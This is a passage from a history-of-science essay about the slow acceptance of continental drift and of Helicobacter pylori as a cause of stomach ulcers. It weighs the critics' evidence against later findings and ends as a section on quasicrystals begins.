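The most formidable opponent was Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge mathematician and geophysicist, who attacked Wegener's forces in his book *The Earth* (1924). A rough calculation, which is not Jeffreys's own, shows how large the gap was. The flight from the poles pushes a continent with only about a millionth of its weight. Suppose a slab of continent is 3,000 km long and delivers all of that push through its front edge. For rock weighing 2,700 kg per cubic metre, the pressure there is

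$$2{,}700 \times 9.8 \times 3{,}000{,}000 \times 10^{-6} \approx 79{,}000 \text{ pascals}$$

which is less than the pressure of the air at sea level. The weight of a mountain 5 km high presses on the rock beneath it with about 130 million pascals, more than 1,600 times as much. If the sea floor were weak enough to yield to the smaller pressure, Jeffreys argued, the Earth could not support mountains at all. He also argued that a tidal pull strong enough to move the continents would stop the Earth's rotation within a year.

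Jeffreys was right that the forces Wegener named could not push continents through a strong sea floor, but his calculation covered only those forces and that kind of motion. In the modern theory, continents ride on plates that include the sea floor around them, rather than ploughing through it. To conclude that drift was impossible, Jeffreys needed to know that no other force or kind of motion was available, and he did not know that. Levy had made a similar leap when he concluded that a trace of matter under a fingernail could not kill.

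### The New York symposium

In November 1926 the American Association of Petroleum Geologists held a symposium on drift in New York. The organiser, the Dutch geologist Willem van Waterschoot van der Gracht, favoured the theory, and the papers, published in 1928, included a short contribution from Wegener. Some participants were cautious rather than hostile. Chester Longwell of Yale, who later opposed drift for many years, wrote in 1926 that the idea in its general form promised to solve "certain troublesome enigmas".

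In *American Intransigence*, Robert Newman (1995) disputes the common view among historians that Americans turned against Wegener at the 1926 New York meeting. Americans had already debated drift widely, and he considers the meeting inconsequential compared with the 1928 volume. He doubts that the volume contains the papers given in New York. He blames the final rejection on a few powerful geologists who ignored foreign opinion, and describes the 1932 articles by Willis and Schuchert as the coup de grâce.

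Some of the criticism was personal. Willis called Wegener an advocate rather than an impartial investigator, and in a 1944 article he called the theory a fairy tale. According to The Mountain Mystery's *100 Years of Drift* (2016), the fossil-plant expert Ralph Chaney dismissed Wegener's work on climate as amateurish, although Wegener and his father-in-law, Wladimir Köppen, had written the leading textbook on ancient climates. But Chaney also had a legitimate scientific objection, that the reconstruction solved one region's climate problem by creating another elsewhere. He complained that Europeans, in rearranging the continents to suit their own fossil forests, "have condemned our forests to freezing".

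### Holmes and the demand for a mechanism

Oreskes's main argument against the textbook story is that geologists did have mechanisms to discuss. Daly suggested that continents slid downhill under gravity over a glassy layer. The Irish geologist John Joly proposed that heat from radioactivity built up until it melted the layer below the crust, and that weak forces could then move the continents. This answered the objection that earthquake waves show the Earth is solid, since it could be solid now and partly molten at other times.

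The British geologist Arthur Holmes offered the most successful idea in a lecture in 1927 and a paper in 1931. He argued that radioactive heat would set up convection in the mantle, the thick layer between the crust and the core. Hot material would rise, spread sideways beneath the crust and sink as it cooled, like soup heating in a pan, and would carry the continents with it. The mantle could do this without being liquid, because a material can be rigid when an earthquake shakes it for seconds and still flow under a steady push lasting millions of years. Holmes's theory avoided Jeffreys's assumption that continents had to push their own way through a rigid floor.

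Many geologists read Holmes and thought he had found the cause of drift, but American opposition barely softened. Oreskes infers that the lack of a mechanism cannot have been the real obstacle. Her inference is supported by the fact that geologists accepted drift in the late 1960s while they were still arguing about what drives the plates. Krill (2011), in *Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century, 1844-1969*, adds that Wegener himself discussed convection in his 1929 edition.

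Holmes showed only that drift was possible. Nobody in 1931 could observe a convection current in the mantle, and his paper did not give geologists a measurement that could test his idea. A plausible mechanism can make a very unlikely claim more credible, but it is not evidence that the thing happened. Jeffreys, for one, never accepted the mechanism, and in 1969 he was still arguing that the laws of physics forbade both convection and drift.

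### Why Americans were more hostile

Oreskes attributes the American reaction to three commitments that geologists had made before Wegener, an argument she develops at book length in *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999).

American geologists objected partly to Wegener's method. They admired the "method of multiple working hypotheses", associated with Thomas Chamberlin of the University of Chicago, in which an investigator weighs observations against several explanations at once and stays close to the facts. Oreskes links this method to democratic ideals, since a good scientist, like a good citizen, was supposed to distrust authority and tolerate rivals. To these geologists, Wegener seemed to have picked his answer first and gathered support for it afterwards. The seismologist Harry Fielding Reid, reviewing Wegener's book in 1922, described it as one of a series of attempts to deduce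 the Earth's features from a hypothesis and said that all of them had failed.

Another was a particular version of isostasy. George Airy had proposed that high ground stands on a deeper root, as in the calculation above. John Henry Pratt had proposed instead that all columns of crust reach the same depth and the higher ones are made of lighter rock. The American surveyors John Hayford and William Bowie adopted Pratt's version because it made the arithmetic manageable, and their predictions of local gravity across the United States were very accurate. Their success confirmed isostasy in general, but colleagues came to treat it as confirming Pratt's version. Drift would squeeze the crust and thicken it in places, which Pratt's version did not allow. Americans therefore rejected drift to protect Pratt's version, although their data had never tested it against Airy's.

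The remaining commitment was to uniformitarianism, the practice of interpreting the past through processes visible today. Historical geologists inferred ancient climates from fossils by assuming that tropical species indicate tropical latitudes. If moving continents kept rearranging the world's oceans and climates, the present might be a poor guide to the past. Schuchert, who worked on the question for at least fifteen years, rejected drift largely for this reason.

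A simpler explanation for North American geologists' rejection of drift is geography. According to NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2*, few of them worked in the Southern Hemisphere, where the best evidence was, so drift addressed problems they weren't studying. In 1937 the South African geologist Alexander du Toit published a thorough synthesis of that evidence, but it had little effect in North America.

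Other historians explain the rejection differently. Newman blames national chauvinism. Mott Greene, whom Pellegrini cites, says Wegener cared whether a theory was plausible and consistent with physical law, while English-speaking geologists wanted proof that its causes existed. Krill accuses Schuchert and Willis of deliberately fudging their evidence for land bridges. His book is openly partisan, and the fact that their theory was bad is not enough to show that they were dishonest.

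Henry Frankel (2012), in *The continental drift controversy*, treats the mechanism as one of several concurrent disputes from the 1920s to the 1950s, and traces the theory's reception region by region. He gives the mechanism more weight than Oreskes does, which fits the record, since people who rejected drift gave various reasons. In an earlier paper he called the theory's eventual acceptance rational. His chapter *Plate Tectonics* (2009) also shows a limit to explanations based on American habits, because before 1966 few earth scientists anywhere accepted drift even as a working hypothesis. American methods may explain the harsher tone in the United States, but Europeans with no attachment to Chamberlin or Pratt mostly stayed unconvinced as well.

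Rachel and Larry Laudan, in a 1989 paper that Pellegrini discusses, argued that scientists who judge theories by different standards can still agree once one theory does best by all of them. In the 1920s, a geologist who prized breadth could rationally favour Wegener, while one who prized careful induction or physical calculation could rationally reject him. Oreskes holds that the evidence for drift was already sufficient and that prior commitments kept scientists from accepting it. But a determined critic could still dispute most of Wegener's evidence by proposing a land bridge, attributing a resemblance to chance or doubting a reconstructed climate. Evidence from the 1950s and 1960s gradually ruled out those objections.

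### Magnetism in old rocks

Palaeomagnetism, the study of ancient magnetism preserved in rocks, reopened the question. When lava cools below a certain temperature, its iron minerals take on the direction of the Earth's magnetic field and can keep it for hundreds of millions of years. The field lies flat at the magnetic equator and points straight down at the north magnetic pole. In between, its angle to the horizontal, $I$, depends on latitude, $\lambda$:

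$$\tan I = 2\tan\lambda$$

A rock whose magnetism dips at 49° therefore formed at a latitude of about 30°, wherever it is now.

In the 1950s Patrick Blackett's group in London and Keith Runcorn's at Cambridge and later Newcastle found that the magnetism of old rocks indicated poles far from today's. Either the continents or the pole could have moved. If only the pole had moved, rocks on every continent would record the same polar track. In 1957 Philip Dubois compared the tracks for Europe and North America and found that they were separated by about as much as the opening of the Atlantic would explain. By the end of the decade, rocks from India and Australia had provided further evidence that the continents had moved.

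Doubters had reasons to question the magnetic evidence. As a student, the Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley found that he could change the magnetic direction of some samples by up to 90° by banging them on a table. In *The Zebra Pattern*, he recalls that John Graham of the Carnegie Institution later showed him how to remove the unstable part of the magnetism with a fading alternating field. Even then, the polar-wander tracks agreed well for younger rocks but became confusing for older ones. Palaeomagnetism made drift respectable again among some geophysicists but did not win over the profession.

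### Stripes on the sea floor

Some old rocks were magnetized in the opposite direction to the Earth's present field. Runcorn thought the field had reversed, so that a compass would once have pointed south. American critics replied in 1953 that certain mixtures of minerals could reverse their magnetism as they cooled. Runcorn was right, but the argument lasted about fifteen years.

Ronald Mason and Arthur Raff towed a magnetometer behind a ship across the northeastern Pacific. Their map, published in 1961, showed long parallel bands of stronger and weaker magnetism, some running for 1,000 km. Mason and Raff tested several explanations, including ridges on the sea bed, and admitted that none worked.

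At about the same time, the American geologists Harry Hess and Robert Dietz revived Holmes's idea of convection in a more specific form. They proposed that molten rock rises at ocean ridges, hardens into new sea floor and moves away on both sides, until the old sea floor sinks back into the mantle at deep trenches. New sea floor records the Earth's magnetic field as it hardens, so if the field reverses from time to time, the sea floor should carry bands of normal and reversed magnetism, parallel to the ridge and matching on either side.

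Morley had this idea after reading Dietz, and he used the Pacific map to estimate the speed. One complete cycle, a strong band plus a weak one, was about 35 km wide. Reversals seemed to happen about every half million years, so a cycle took about a million years:

$$\frac{35 \text{ km}}{1{,}000{,}000 \text{ years}} = \frac{3{,}500{,}000 \text{ cm}}{1{,}000{,}000 \text{ years}} = 3.5 \text{ cm a year}$$

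The sea floor on each side of such a ridge would move at 3.5 cm a year, so two continents on opposite sides would separate at 7 cm a year. Morley warned that the figure was correct only to within an order of magnitude, because nobody had accurate dates for the reversals. Even so, it was physically reasonable, unlike Wegener's 36 metres a year.

### Morley's rejected paper

Morley sent his short paper to *Nature* in February 1963. The journal rejected it about two months later, saying it had no room. He then sent it to the *Journal of Geophysical Research*, which kept it until late August and returned it with an anonymous referee's note. According to Morley's later quotation of the note, the referee found the idea interesting, "I suppose", but better suited to a talk over martinis than to the journal. *Early Work Leading to the Explanation of the Banded Geomagnetic Imprinting* (Morley, 1986),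 an earlier account, has the referee recommending a cocktail party, so the famous wording probably depends partly on his memory. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Seafloor Spreading (1963)* states that both journals found the idea too speculative, but Morley's accounts give that reason only for the second.

"Magnetic Anomalies over Oceanic Ridges", by Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews of Cambridge, appeared in *Nature* on 7 September 1963 and contained essentially the same explanation. Morley could no longer publish his version without seeming to copy theirs. Geologists now usually call the idea the Vine–Matthews–Morley hypothesis.

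Morley blamed the referees' expertise, arguing that experts had a stake in the debate and might resent a good idea from another laboratory. He had no direct evidence of this, since he did not know who the referee was. It was fair to call the paper speculation, because it combined three unproven claims (drift, sea-floor spreading and field reversals) and relied on other people's data, whereas Vine and Matthews also had a new magnetic survey of a ridge in the Indian Ocean. But the referee seems to have undervalued a speculative paper. Morley's idea made predictions that ships could check, which Holmes's paper did not.

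Morley also presented the idea to about 40 geologists and geophysicists in Quebec City that June, and nobody asked a question. He later thought that probably no one in the room had read about sea-floor spreading or rock magnetism, and that he had explained the idea too briefly. Vine told him in 1982 that the published paper had also been poorly received at first. The rejections deprived Morley of the credit but delayed the idea by only a few months.

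### 1966 and 1967

For three years the explanation of the stripes was promising, but the evidence for it was mixed. Researchers at Columbia University's Lamont Geological Observatory, led by Maurice Ewing, held much of the world's ocean data and argued that the magnetic measurements did not match the prediction.

The decisive measurements came from the research ship *Eltanin*, which had crossed the ridge between the Pacific and Antarctica. Walter Pitman and James Heirtzler of Lamont published the results in 1966. The magnetic profile on one side of the ridge was nearly a mirror image of the other for hundreds of kilometres. By then, other researchers had independently dated reversals of the Earth's magnetic field from lava flows on land. The boundaries between the magnetic bands lay where those dates predicted if the seafloor had moved away from the ridge at a steady 4.5 cm a year, about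 32 km out for the reversal 0.7 million years ago and about 112 km out for the one 2.5 million years ago.

Fixists, the geologists who believed that continents stay put, could explain shared fossils by land bridges and strange magnetic directions by unstable rocks. They had far more trouble explaining why the magnetic bands on the sea floor were symmetrical about a ridge and matched the timing of magnetic reversals recorded in lavas on land. Earthquakes provided another test of drift. In 1965 the Canadian geophysicist Tuzo Wilson had predicted that the faults that offset the ridges would slip in the opposite direction to the one their shape suggests. Lynn Sykes at Lamont confirmed this from earthquake records.

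Most specialists changed their minds within about a year. Ewing's group accepted sea-floor spreading in 1966 and 1967, and by the end of 1967 so had nearly everyone who had followed the work. In 1967 and 1968 Dan McKenzie and Robert Parker, and separately Jason Morgan, described the motions as rotations of rigid plates on a sphere. Their description became plate tectonics, which by the early 1970s was the unifying theory of the earth sciences.

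The wider profession accepted drift more slowly. In a survey of American geologists that Pellegrini discusses, 22% had accepted it before 1961 and about 87% by 1977. Most of those who knew the new literature well had accepted drift before 1970, but many later converts knew as little of that literature as the remaining opponents did. Pellegrini concludes that evidence mainly strengthens the views of people who already agree, and that new university teachers and a broader shift towards seeing nature as changeable explain much of the remaining change in opinion.

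That may well describe geologists who adopted the theory from colleagues and courses. It doesn't fit the Lamont group, whose members had argued against sea-floor spreading and changed their minds when their own data came in. The speed of the change also doesn't suggest that the field was waiting for older scientists to die. Works in Progress' *On the origin of continents* puts the shift from fringe idea to full acceptance at about ten years, "with nary a funeral in sight". Some opponents held out. Jeffreys complained in 1969 of "biased propaganda in favour of continental drift", and in 1972 Paul Wesson published a list of 74 objections to drift and plate tectonics.

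## Helicobacter pylori and stomach ulcers, 1982 to 1994

In 1982 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, two doctors at the Royal Perth Hospital in Australia, found spiral bacteria in the stomachs of most of the ulcer patients they examined. They soon suspected that the bacteria, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, caused the ulcers. Many stomach specialists thought the idea absurd. In 1994 a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) panel recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients, and Marshall and Warren later won a Nobel Prize. Some of the medical elite were scornful, as in the popular version of the story (e.g. Weintraub 2010, *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth*), in which they were wrong and did not want to hear otherwise. But the evidence that infection causes ulcers was also thin for several years.

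### Acid, stress and a sterile stomach

A peptic ulcer is an open sore in the stomach (a gastric ulcer) or in the duodenum, the first part of the intestine (a duodenal ulcer). Up to 10% of people get one. By the early 1980s most specialists thought that excess acid was the main cause. Karl Schwarz had coined the phrase "no acid, no ulcer" in 1910, and the surgeon Lester Dragstedt later showed that strong acid alone could produce ulcers. In the 1940s Dragstedt introduced vagotomy, an operation that cuts the nerve controlling acid secretion, and it remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s.

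Drugs that reduce acid, such as cimetidine and ranitidine, then strengthened the case for the acid theory, so it rested on data as well as habit. In Science-Based Medicine's *H pylori plausibility and Greek tragedy*, the physician Kimball Atwood points out that neutralising or suppressing acid healed more than 90% of ulcers, compared with about 30% for a placebo.

Stress was one proposed explanation for the excess acid. In 1934 Franz Alexander proposed that suppressed desires, such as a wish to be fed, caused ulcers, and others looked for an "ulcer personality". Ulcers became so common among soldiers in the Second World War that British doctors called them "war ulcers". By the 1980s specialists put more weight on acid, but stress remained a possible indirect cause because animals secrete more acid under stress.

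Most doctors also believed that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to do more than pass through. Even salmonella survives normal stomach acid for only a few minutes. When Marshall and Warren began, nobody knew that *H. pylori* survives by burrowing beneath the mucus that lines the stomach and producing ammonia, which neutralises the acid around it.

An obvious weakness of the acid theory was that ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking acid-reducing drugs. Specialists attributed this to an underlying tendency that treatment did not affect.

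### Palmer's study and the earlier bacterial theory

Researchers had reported bacteria in the human stomach since the nineteenth century. In 1940 Stone Freedberg and Louis Barron found spiral bacteria in up to 37% of stomachs that surgeons had removed. In 1954 the prominent American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer published a much larger study of 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy, and reported no such bacteria in their stomach linings. He had not used the silver stain that makes them easy to see. Freedberg and Barron had warned, in the paper Palmer cited, that the method he used was unsuitable.

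Many historical accounts treat Palmer's study as the turning point. In these accounts, which Šešelja and Straßer summarise in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, researchers pursued the acid and bacterial theories side by side until 1954. Palmer's result then supposedly established that bacteria could not live in the stomach and turned researchers away from the bacterial theory for decades.

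Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, tested this by searching the text of 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. The word "acid", or a word containing it, appeared in 145 of them. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed them in any detail. The search covered a single database and missed papers in other languages, but a theory with a strong following would probably have appeared in more of the papers it did cover. Most researchers seem to have abandoned the bacterial theory before Palmer published.

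By 1950, doctors had seen bacterial explanations of illness fail, sometimes with great harm to patients, so they had some reason to doubt a new one. In the early twentieth century, one researcher blamed ulcers on a common gut bacterium, and Edward Rosenow blamed them on streptococci, which he thought spread through the blood from infected teeth and tonsils. Other laboratories could not reproduce either result. Rosenow recommended removing the infected parts, which was dangerous and often pointless, since people can live healthily with such infections. Atwood recalls that some psychiatrists of the same era treated insanity as a bacterial disease by removing patients' teeth, tonsils and even colons.

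Palmer may still have discouraged the few who remained interested. Researchers kept finding bacteria after 1954 but explained them away. In 1975 Howard Steer and Duncan Colin-Jones saw them in 80% of patients with gastric ulcers and misidentified them as *Pseudomonas*, a possible contaminant.

### One hundred patients

Warren, a pathologist, noticed spiral bacteria in a routine stomach biopsy in 1979. Over the next two years he saw them in many more biopsies, usually alongside gastritis, inflammation of the stomach lining. Stomach specialists showed little interest until 1981, when Marshall, a trainee, needed a research project.

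Their main study ran for 12 weeks in 1982. The hospital examined 184 patients with an endoscope, a flexible viewing tube, and 100 of them took part. Most of the others had come without a booking, so the researchers could not invite them in time. Doctors took two extra samples from each participant, away from any ulcer. Warren graded one for inflammation and used a silver stain to look for bacteria in it. The laboratory tried to grow bacteria from the other. Separate departments coded the results, and nobody saw a patient's complete record until the statistician had received all the results.

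At first the laboratory threw away its culture plates after two days, and nothing grew from the first 34 patients. Then one plate stayed in the incubator for six days over the Easter holiday, and colonies appeared. The laboratory eventually grew the bacterium from 11 patients.

The gastritis figures come from *Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach of patients with gastritis* (Marshall and Warren, 1984). The ulcer figures come from *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (1997), a history of the episode by the philosopher of science Paul Thagard.

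| Patients | Share with spiral bacteria |
|---|---|
| Active gastritis under the microscope | 38 of 40 (95%) |
| No inflammation under the microscope | 2 of 31 (6%) |
| Duodenal ulcer | 13 of 13 (100%) |
| Gastric ulcer | 77% |
| Stomach looked normal through the endoscope | 50% |
| All participants | 58 of 100 |

The link with gastritis was very strong. It also held among the 69 patients without ulcers, so the bacteria had not simply settled in ulcers that were already there. The evidence for a link with ulcers was weaker because there were fewer ulcer patients and the bacteria were so common. Still, chance was an unlikely explanation. If duodenal ulcer had nothing to do with infection and each patient had a 58% chance of carrying the bacteria, all 13 duodenal ulcer patients would carry them in only about one in 1,200 studies. But half the patients whose stomachs looked normal also had the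 bacteria, so infection did not always lead to an ulcer.

Marshall and Warren considered the alternative explanation that antacids, milk or cimetidine might have weakened the stomach's acid barrier and let the bacteria in, but the patients' questionnaires gave no sign of this. They admitted surprise at the link with duodenal ulcers, since they had found the bacteria in the stomach. One promising clue was that bismuth, the only ulcer treatment that seemed to reduce relapses, killed the bacteria. They wrote that a study of this kind could not prove cause and effect, but that they believed the bacteria were related to gastritis and probably to ulcers.

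In January 1983 Marshall submitted a report to the Australian Gastroenterology Society's meeting, arguing that the bacteria might cause ulcers. The society accepted 59 of 67 submissions but rejected his, although the claim was correct. The rejection kept the idea out of that meeting but did not prevent its publication. *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, printed letters from Warren and Marshall later that year and their full study in June 1984.

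Rollason, Stone and Rhodes (1984), in *Spiral organisms in endoscopic biopsies of the human stomach*, examined 310 biopsies from Birmingham hospitals and found spiral bacteria in 42%. They confirmed the link with gastritis but found no significant link with peptic ulcers, so a careful reader in 1984 could accept that the bacteria existed and occurred with gastritis, and still doubt that they caused ulcers.

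Bacteriologists quickly accepted that a new species lived in the stomach, because they could stain it and grow it themselves, but many stomach specialists dismissed the claim that it caused ulcers. Martin Blaser, an infectious disease researcher, remembered a talk Marshall gave in 1983 as "the most preposterous thing I'd ever heard". The cancer researcher David Forman thought the theory was crazy but worth disproving. Both later studied the bacterium, and Forman concluded that it was a major factor in ulcers and stomach cancer.

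### Marshall's self-infection

Marshall wanted to meet Koch's postulates, the traditional standard for showing that a microbe causes a disease. In the version by Koch's colleague Friedrich Loeffler, a researcher must find the microbe consistently in diseased tissue, grow it in pure culture, and then produce the disease with that culture. Marshall and Warren had met the first two conditions by 1984, but Marshall failed when he tried to infect pigs.

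Barry Marshall then tested the bacteria on himself. An endoscopy first confirmed that he had no stomach disease. In July 1984, according to the Lasker Foundation's *Gut feeling*, he had a technician scrape two dishes of the bacteria into beef broth, and he drank it. After a week he was vomiting and had foul breath, and a biopsy showed gastritis and spiral bacteria in his stomach. He and his colleagues published the result in 1985.

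The experiment supported the claim that the bacteria could cause gastritis in a healthy person. Without it, a critic could argue that the bacteria merely moved into stomachs that were already inflamed. But the experiment had only one subject, who knew what he had swallowed and expected to fall ill. Researchers later strengthened the evidence by causing gastritis in germ-free piglets by feeding them the bacteria.

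Marshall developed gastritis, not an ulcer, although the headline of Weintraub's article said he "gave himself an ulcer". The gastritis cleared up on its own, so he never had the lasting infection that might have led to an ulcer. Even a lasting infection in one person would have been a poor test of whether the bacterium causes ulcers, because most infected people never develop one.

In 1995 the physician John Graham still objected in *The Lancet* that nobody had produced an ulcer by infecting a person or an animal, so *H. pylori* might be an opportunist that accompanies ulcers without causing them. He therefore thought official bodies were wrong to recommend treatment. Thagard replies that meeting Koch's postulates is sufficient to show causation but not necessary. Koch himself could not reproduce cholera in animals, and nobody has grown the leprosy bacterium in pure culture, yet doctors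 accept that microbes cause both diseases. In Thagard's view the third postulate matters because the researcher changes the supposed cause and observes the effect on the disease. Removing the microbe to see whether the disease goes away is a test of the same kind.

### Trials of clearing the infection

Marshall, Warren and the microbiologist Stewart Goodwin ran the first large test of this kind in Perth in 1985 and 1986. They randomly assigned 100 patients who had both a duodenal ulcer and the infection to eight weeks of cimetidine or bismuth. Each patient also received either the antibiotic tinidazole or a placebo. At ten weeks, ulcers had healed in 92% of patients who no longer had detectable bacteria and in 61% of the others. Over twelve months, the ulcer came back in 21% of patients who had cleared the infection and in 84% of those who had not. Seven years later, 3% of uninfected patients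 had an active ulcer, compared with 20% of infected patients.

These percentages compare patients whose infection cleared with those whose infection did not, and the researchers could not assign that outcome at random. Patients whose infection cleared may have differed in other ways, such as taking their pills more reliably. Such differences would not easily explain a gap between 84% and 21%, but a comparison of the treatment groups would be stronger evidence.

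In 1991 Walter Peterson, an American specialist, suggested that bismuth might heal ulcers by protecting the stomach lining, regardless of its effect on bacteria. Bismuth also darkens the stools, so patients could guess which treatment they were on. Good Morning America later quoted Peterson as a former member of the sceptical majority who thought Marshall "came across as a zealot", but his objection was specific and researchers could test it.

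David Graham and his colleagues in Houston compared ranitidine alone with ranitidine plus bismuth and two antibiotics between 1988 and 1990. All 47 patients whose ulcers healed on ranitidine alone were still infected when treatment ended, and the ulcer came back in 95% of them. No patient who had cleared the bacteria became infected again. The effect was almost as strong for gastric ulcers. But the Houston treatment included bismuth, so the trial did not resolve Peterson's objection.

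In an Austrian trial published in 1993, Hentschel and colleagues gave patients the acid-reducing drug ranitidine, either alone or with the antibiotics amoxicillin and metronidazole, but no bismuth. Thagard reports that duodenal ulcers came back in 85% of patients who received only ranitidine and in 2% of those who also received the antibiotics, though the 2% may cover only patients whose infection cleared. Either way, antibiotics without bismuth prevented most relapses. In 1994 another group healed duodenal ulcers by clearing the infection without any acid-reducing drug.

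In February 1994, the NIH panel recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients infected with *H. pylori*. It considered the sharp fall in relapses after treatment the strongest evidence that the bacteria helped cause ulcers, and noted that the evidence was better for duodenal ulcers than for gastric ones. It concluded that infection appeared to play an important contributory role, but did not name *H. pylori* as the only cause. About a third of gastric ulcers come from aspirin and similar painkillers.

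### How long acceptance needed to take

Atwood attributes the delay in the discovery to technical limits rather than stubbornness or professional jealousy. Doctors could not safely take samples from the stomachs of living patients on a large scale until flexible endoscopes became widely available in the late 1970s. Bacteriologists also had to learn to grow delicate organisms that need low oxygen and several days in an incubator. Atwood adds that medicine was not generally hostile to claims about new infections. In the same period doctors accepted bacteria as the cause of Lyme disease, Legionnaires' disease and toxic shock syndrome, and a virus as the cause of AIDS.

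The trial dates support him for the years after 1984. Researchers studying relapse had to recruit patients, treat them for about eight weeks and follow them for at least a year. The Perth results appeared in 1988, the Houston results in 1992 and the Austrian results in 1993, and the NIH panel met about a year later. As with continental drift, most specialists changed their minds soon after evidence answered their main objections.

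Part of the ten-year delay was probably avoidable. Large hospitals could have started trials without bismuth in 1985, and more of them might have done so if they had taken the idea seriously. Early ridicule may therefore have added a few years to the delay, during which patients kept relapsing on acid-reducing drugs. Ordinary doctors took even longer to accept the idea. Thagard attributes this partly to the treatment, which could require 15 pills a day and cause nausea and diarrhoea, whereas acid-reducing drugs reliably made patients feel better.

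The rejection of John Lykoudis (died 1980), a general practitioner in Greece, was more clearly unfair. In 1958 he concluded that ulcers were infectious and began treating them with a mixture of antibiotics. He later claimed to have treated 30,000 patients with almost perfect results. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his manuscript in 1966, and the Greek authorities repeatedly refused to approve the drug. In 1967 he asked the health minister for a trial in which professors would give 50 patients his treatment and 50 the usual one. He wrote that he understood why the authorities would not approve the drug, but not "their refusal to test it". The government turned him down, and the next year a medical disciplinary committee fined him for distributing an unapproved medicine.

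Atwood thinks Lykoudis was treated unfairly, but he also explains why officials doubted him. Lykoudis never saw or grew the bacterium, and when officials asked which organism he was treating, he could not argue convincingly for any. His evidence was patients' testimony, and his notes did not record how each patient fared. Quacks offer the same kind of evidence, so in 1967 nobody could have told him apart from one by reading his claims, but the trial he proposed would have shown the difference. Like examining Semmelweis's figures, which a commission never did, the trial would have taken little effort compared with what it could have settled. The officials' doubts about his evidence were a reason to run it.

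### Thagard's account of how beliefs changed

Thagard explains both the rejection and the acceptance by explanatory coherence, his account of how people choose between competing explanations. If one belief explains another, the two cohere, and a person has reason to accept both or reject both. If two beliefs contradict each other or offer rival explanations of the same fact, they conflict, and a person has reason to accept one and reject the other. Observations start with an advantage, but people can still reject them. People settle on the set of beliefs that fits as many of these relations as possible, giving more weight to the more important ones.

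As a simplified example, suppose a specialist in 1983 accepts that acid drugs heal ulcers and that Warren's slides contain bacteria. The acid theory explains the healing, and either infection or contamination would explain the slides. Infection also conflicts with the acid theory, with contamination and with the belief that the stomach is sterile. These three explanations and three conflicts make six links, which the example counts equally. A specialist who rejects infection and keeps the other three beliefs satisfies five links. One who accepts infection and drops the other three satisfies only four, because nothing now explains why the drugs work and contamination no longer accounts for the slides.

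By 1995, hundreds of laboratories had studied the bacterium, so researchers no longer believed that the stomach was sterile or that the bacteria found there were contaminants. The trials had also shown that clearing the infection prevents relapse, which the bacterial theory explained and the acid theory did not. Some researchers thought the infection increased acid secretion, so a person could believe in both causes. In Thagard's computer simulations of his fuller networks, the bacterial theory was rejected under the 1983 beliefs and accepted under those of 1995.

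Thagard preferred this to a Bayesian account because he saw no non-arbitrary way to assign the necessary probabilities. His own method has a similar problem, because he chose which beliefs and links to include when he already knew the outcome. A simulation that matches history is therefore only weak support. His account is more persuasive about why experts disagreed. Marshall was new to stomach medicine and had a background in infectious diseases, so he had to give up few beliefs to accept the theory. Warren had examined too many slides to believe the bacteria were contamination. Established specialists had more beliefs to revise and less direct experience of the bacteria.

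Marshall at first expected specialists to accept the theory quickly. After its hostile reception, he decided that only a new generation of specialists would accept it. Thagard notes that both predictions were wrong, because acceptance was slow but many of the original sceptics changed their minds.

### Zollman's network model

The philosopher Kevin Zollman used the ulcer story to illustrate a possible danger in sharing results too quickly. In his model, scientists choose repeatedly between two methods, such as treating ulcers as an acid disease or as an infection. Each method has a fixed but unknown success rate. In every round, each scientist uses whichever method currently looks better to them, then updates their estimates by Bayes' theorem, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. In some communities everyone is connected to everyone else, while in others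 each scientist is connected to only a few colleagues.

Scientists in the model learn about a method only if somebody is using it. Suppose that ten scientists know the old treatment works 50% of the time. The new one really works 60% of the time, and they all estimate its success rate at 55%, a belief as strong as if they had seen 11 successes in 20 patients. One of them tries it on 20 patients and by bad luck sees only 8 successes. Anyone who reads the result now has an estimate of

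$$\frac{11 + 8}{20 + 20} = 47.5\%$$

and goes back to the old treatment. If all ten read it, nobody uses the new treatment again, and no later result can correct the mistake. If only two neighbours read it, the other seven carry on. When one of the doubters hears of an ordinary result from a colleague, 12 successes in 20, the estimate rises to 31 out of 60, or about 52%, and the doubter returns to the new treatment.

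In Zollman's simulations, sparsely connected communities settled on the better method more often than fully connected ones, but took longer. He wrote that, in hindsight, "Palmer's study was too influential" and that the bacterial theory might have been accepted sooner if fewer people had read or believed it.

Radomski and colleagues reject this reading of the history. If most researchers had abandoned the bacterial theory before 1954, Palmer's result cannot have driven them away. They also point out that ulcer researchers in the 1940s and 1950s weighed several causes at once, including acid, stress and heredity, rather than choosing between two theories. They find it implausible that a widely read study would go unchallenged, because more readers means more people who might spot the flaw. They found no other historical case that clearly fits the model, and they conclude that the model describes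 something that could happen, but that there is no evidence it has.

Palmer's error also differed from the one in the model, which larger samples make less likely. In the example above, a scientist gets a result bad enough to put colleagues off about 6% of the time with 20 patients, but only about 0.1% of the time with 200. Palmer examined 1,180 people and was still wrong, because his stain could not reliably detect the bacteria. Another thousand biopsies with the same stain would have misled people further. Slower communication would have helped only if someone who had not heard of Palmer's result had used a silver stain.

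One part of the model does fit the ulcer story, whoever or whatever caused the bacterial theory's decline. Once researchers stopped testing the theory, they stopped producing the evidence that could have revived it, even though pathologists kept seeing the bacteria. Warren found them in 1979 while examining a biopsy from a man with indigestion as part of his ordinary work, not while testing the theory.

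## Quasicrystals, 1982 to 1992

On 8 April 1982, the Israeli materials scientist Dan Shechtman examined an alloy of aluminium and manganese in his electron microscope and saw a pattern that crystallographers thought impossible. The atoms seemed to be as well ordered as those of a crystal, but with a symmetry that no crystal could have. Scientists now call such materials quasicrystals, and Shechtman won the 2011 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering them.

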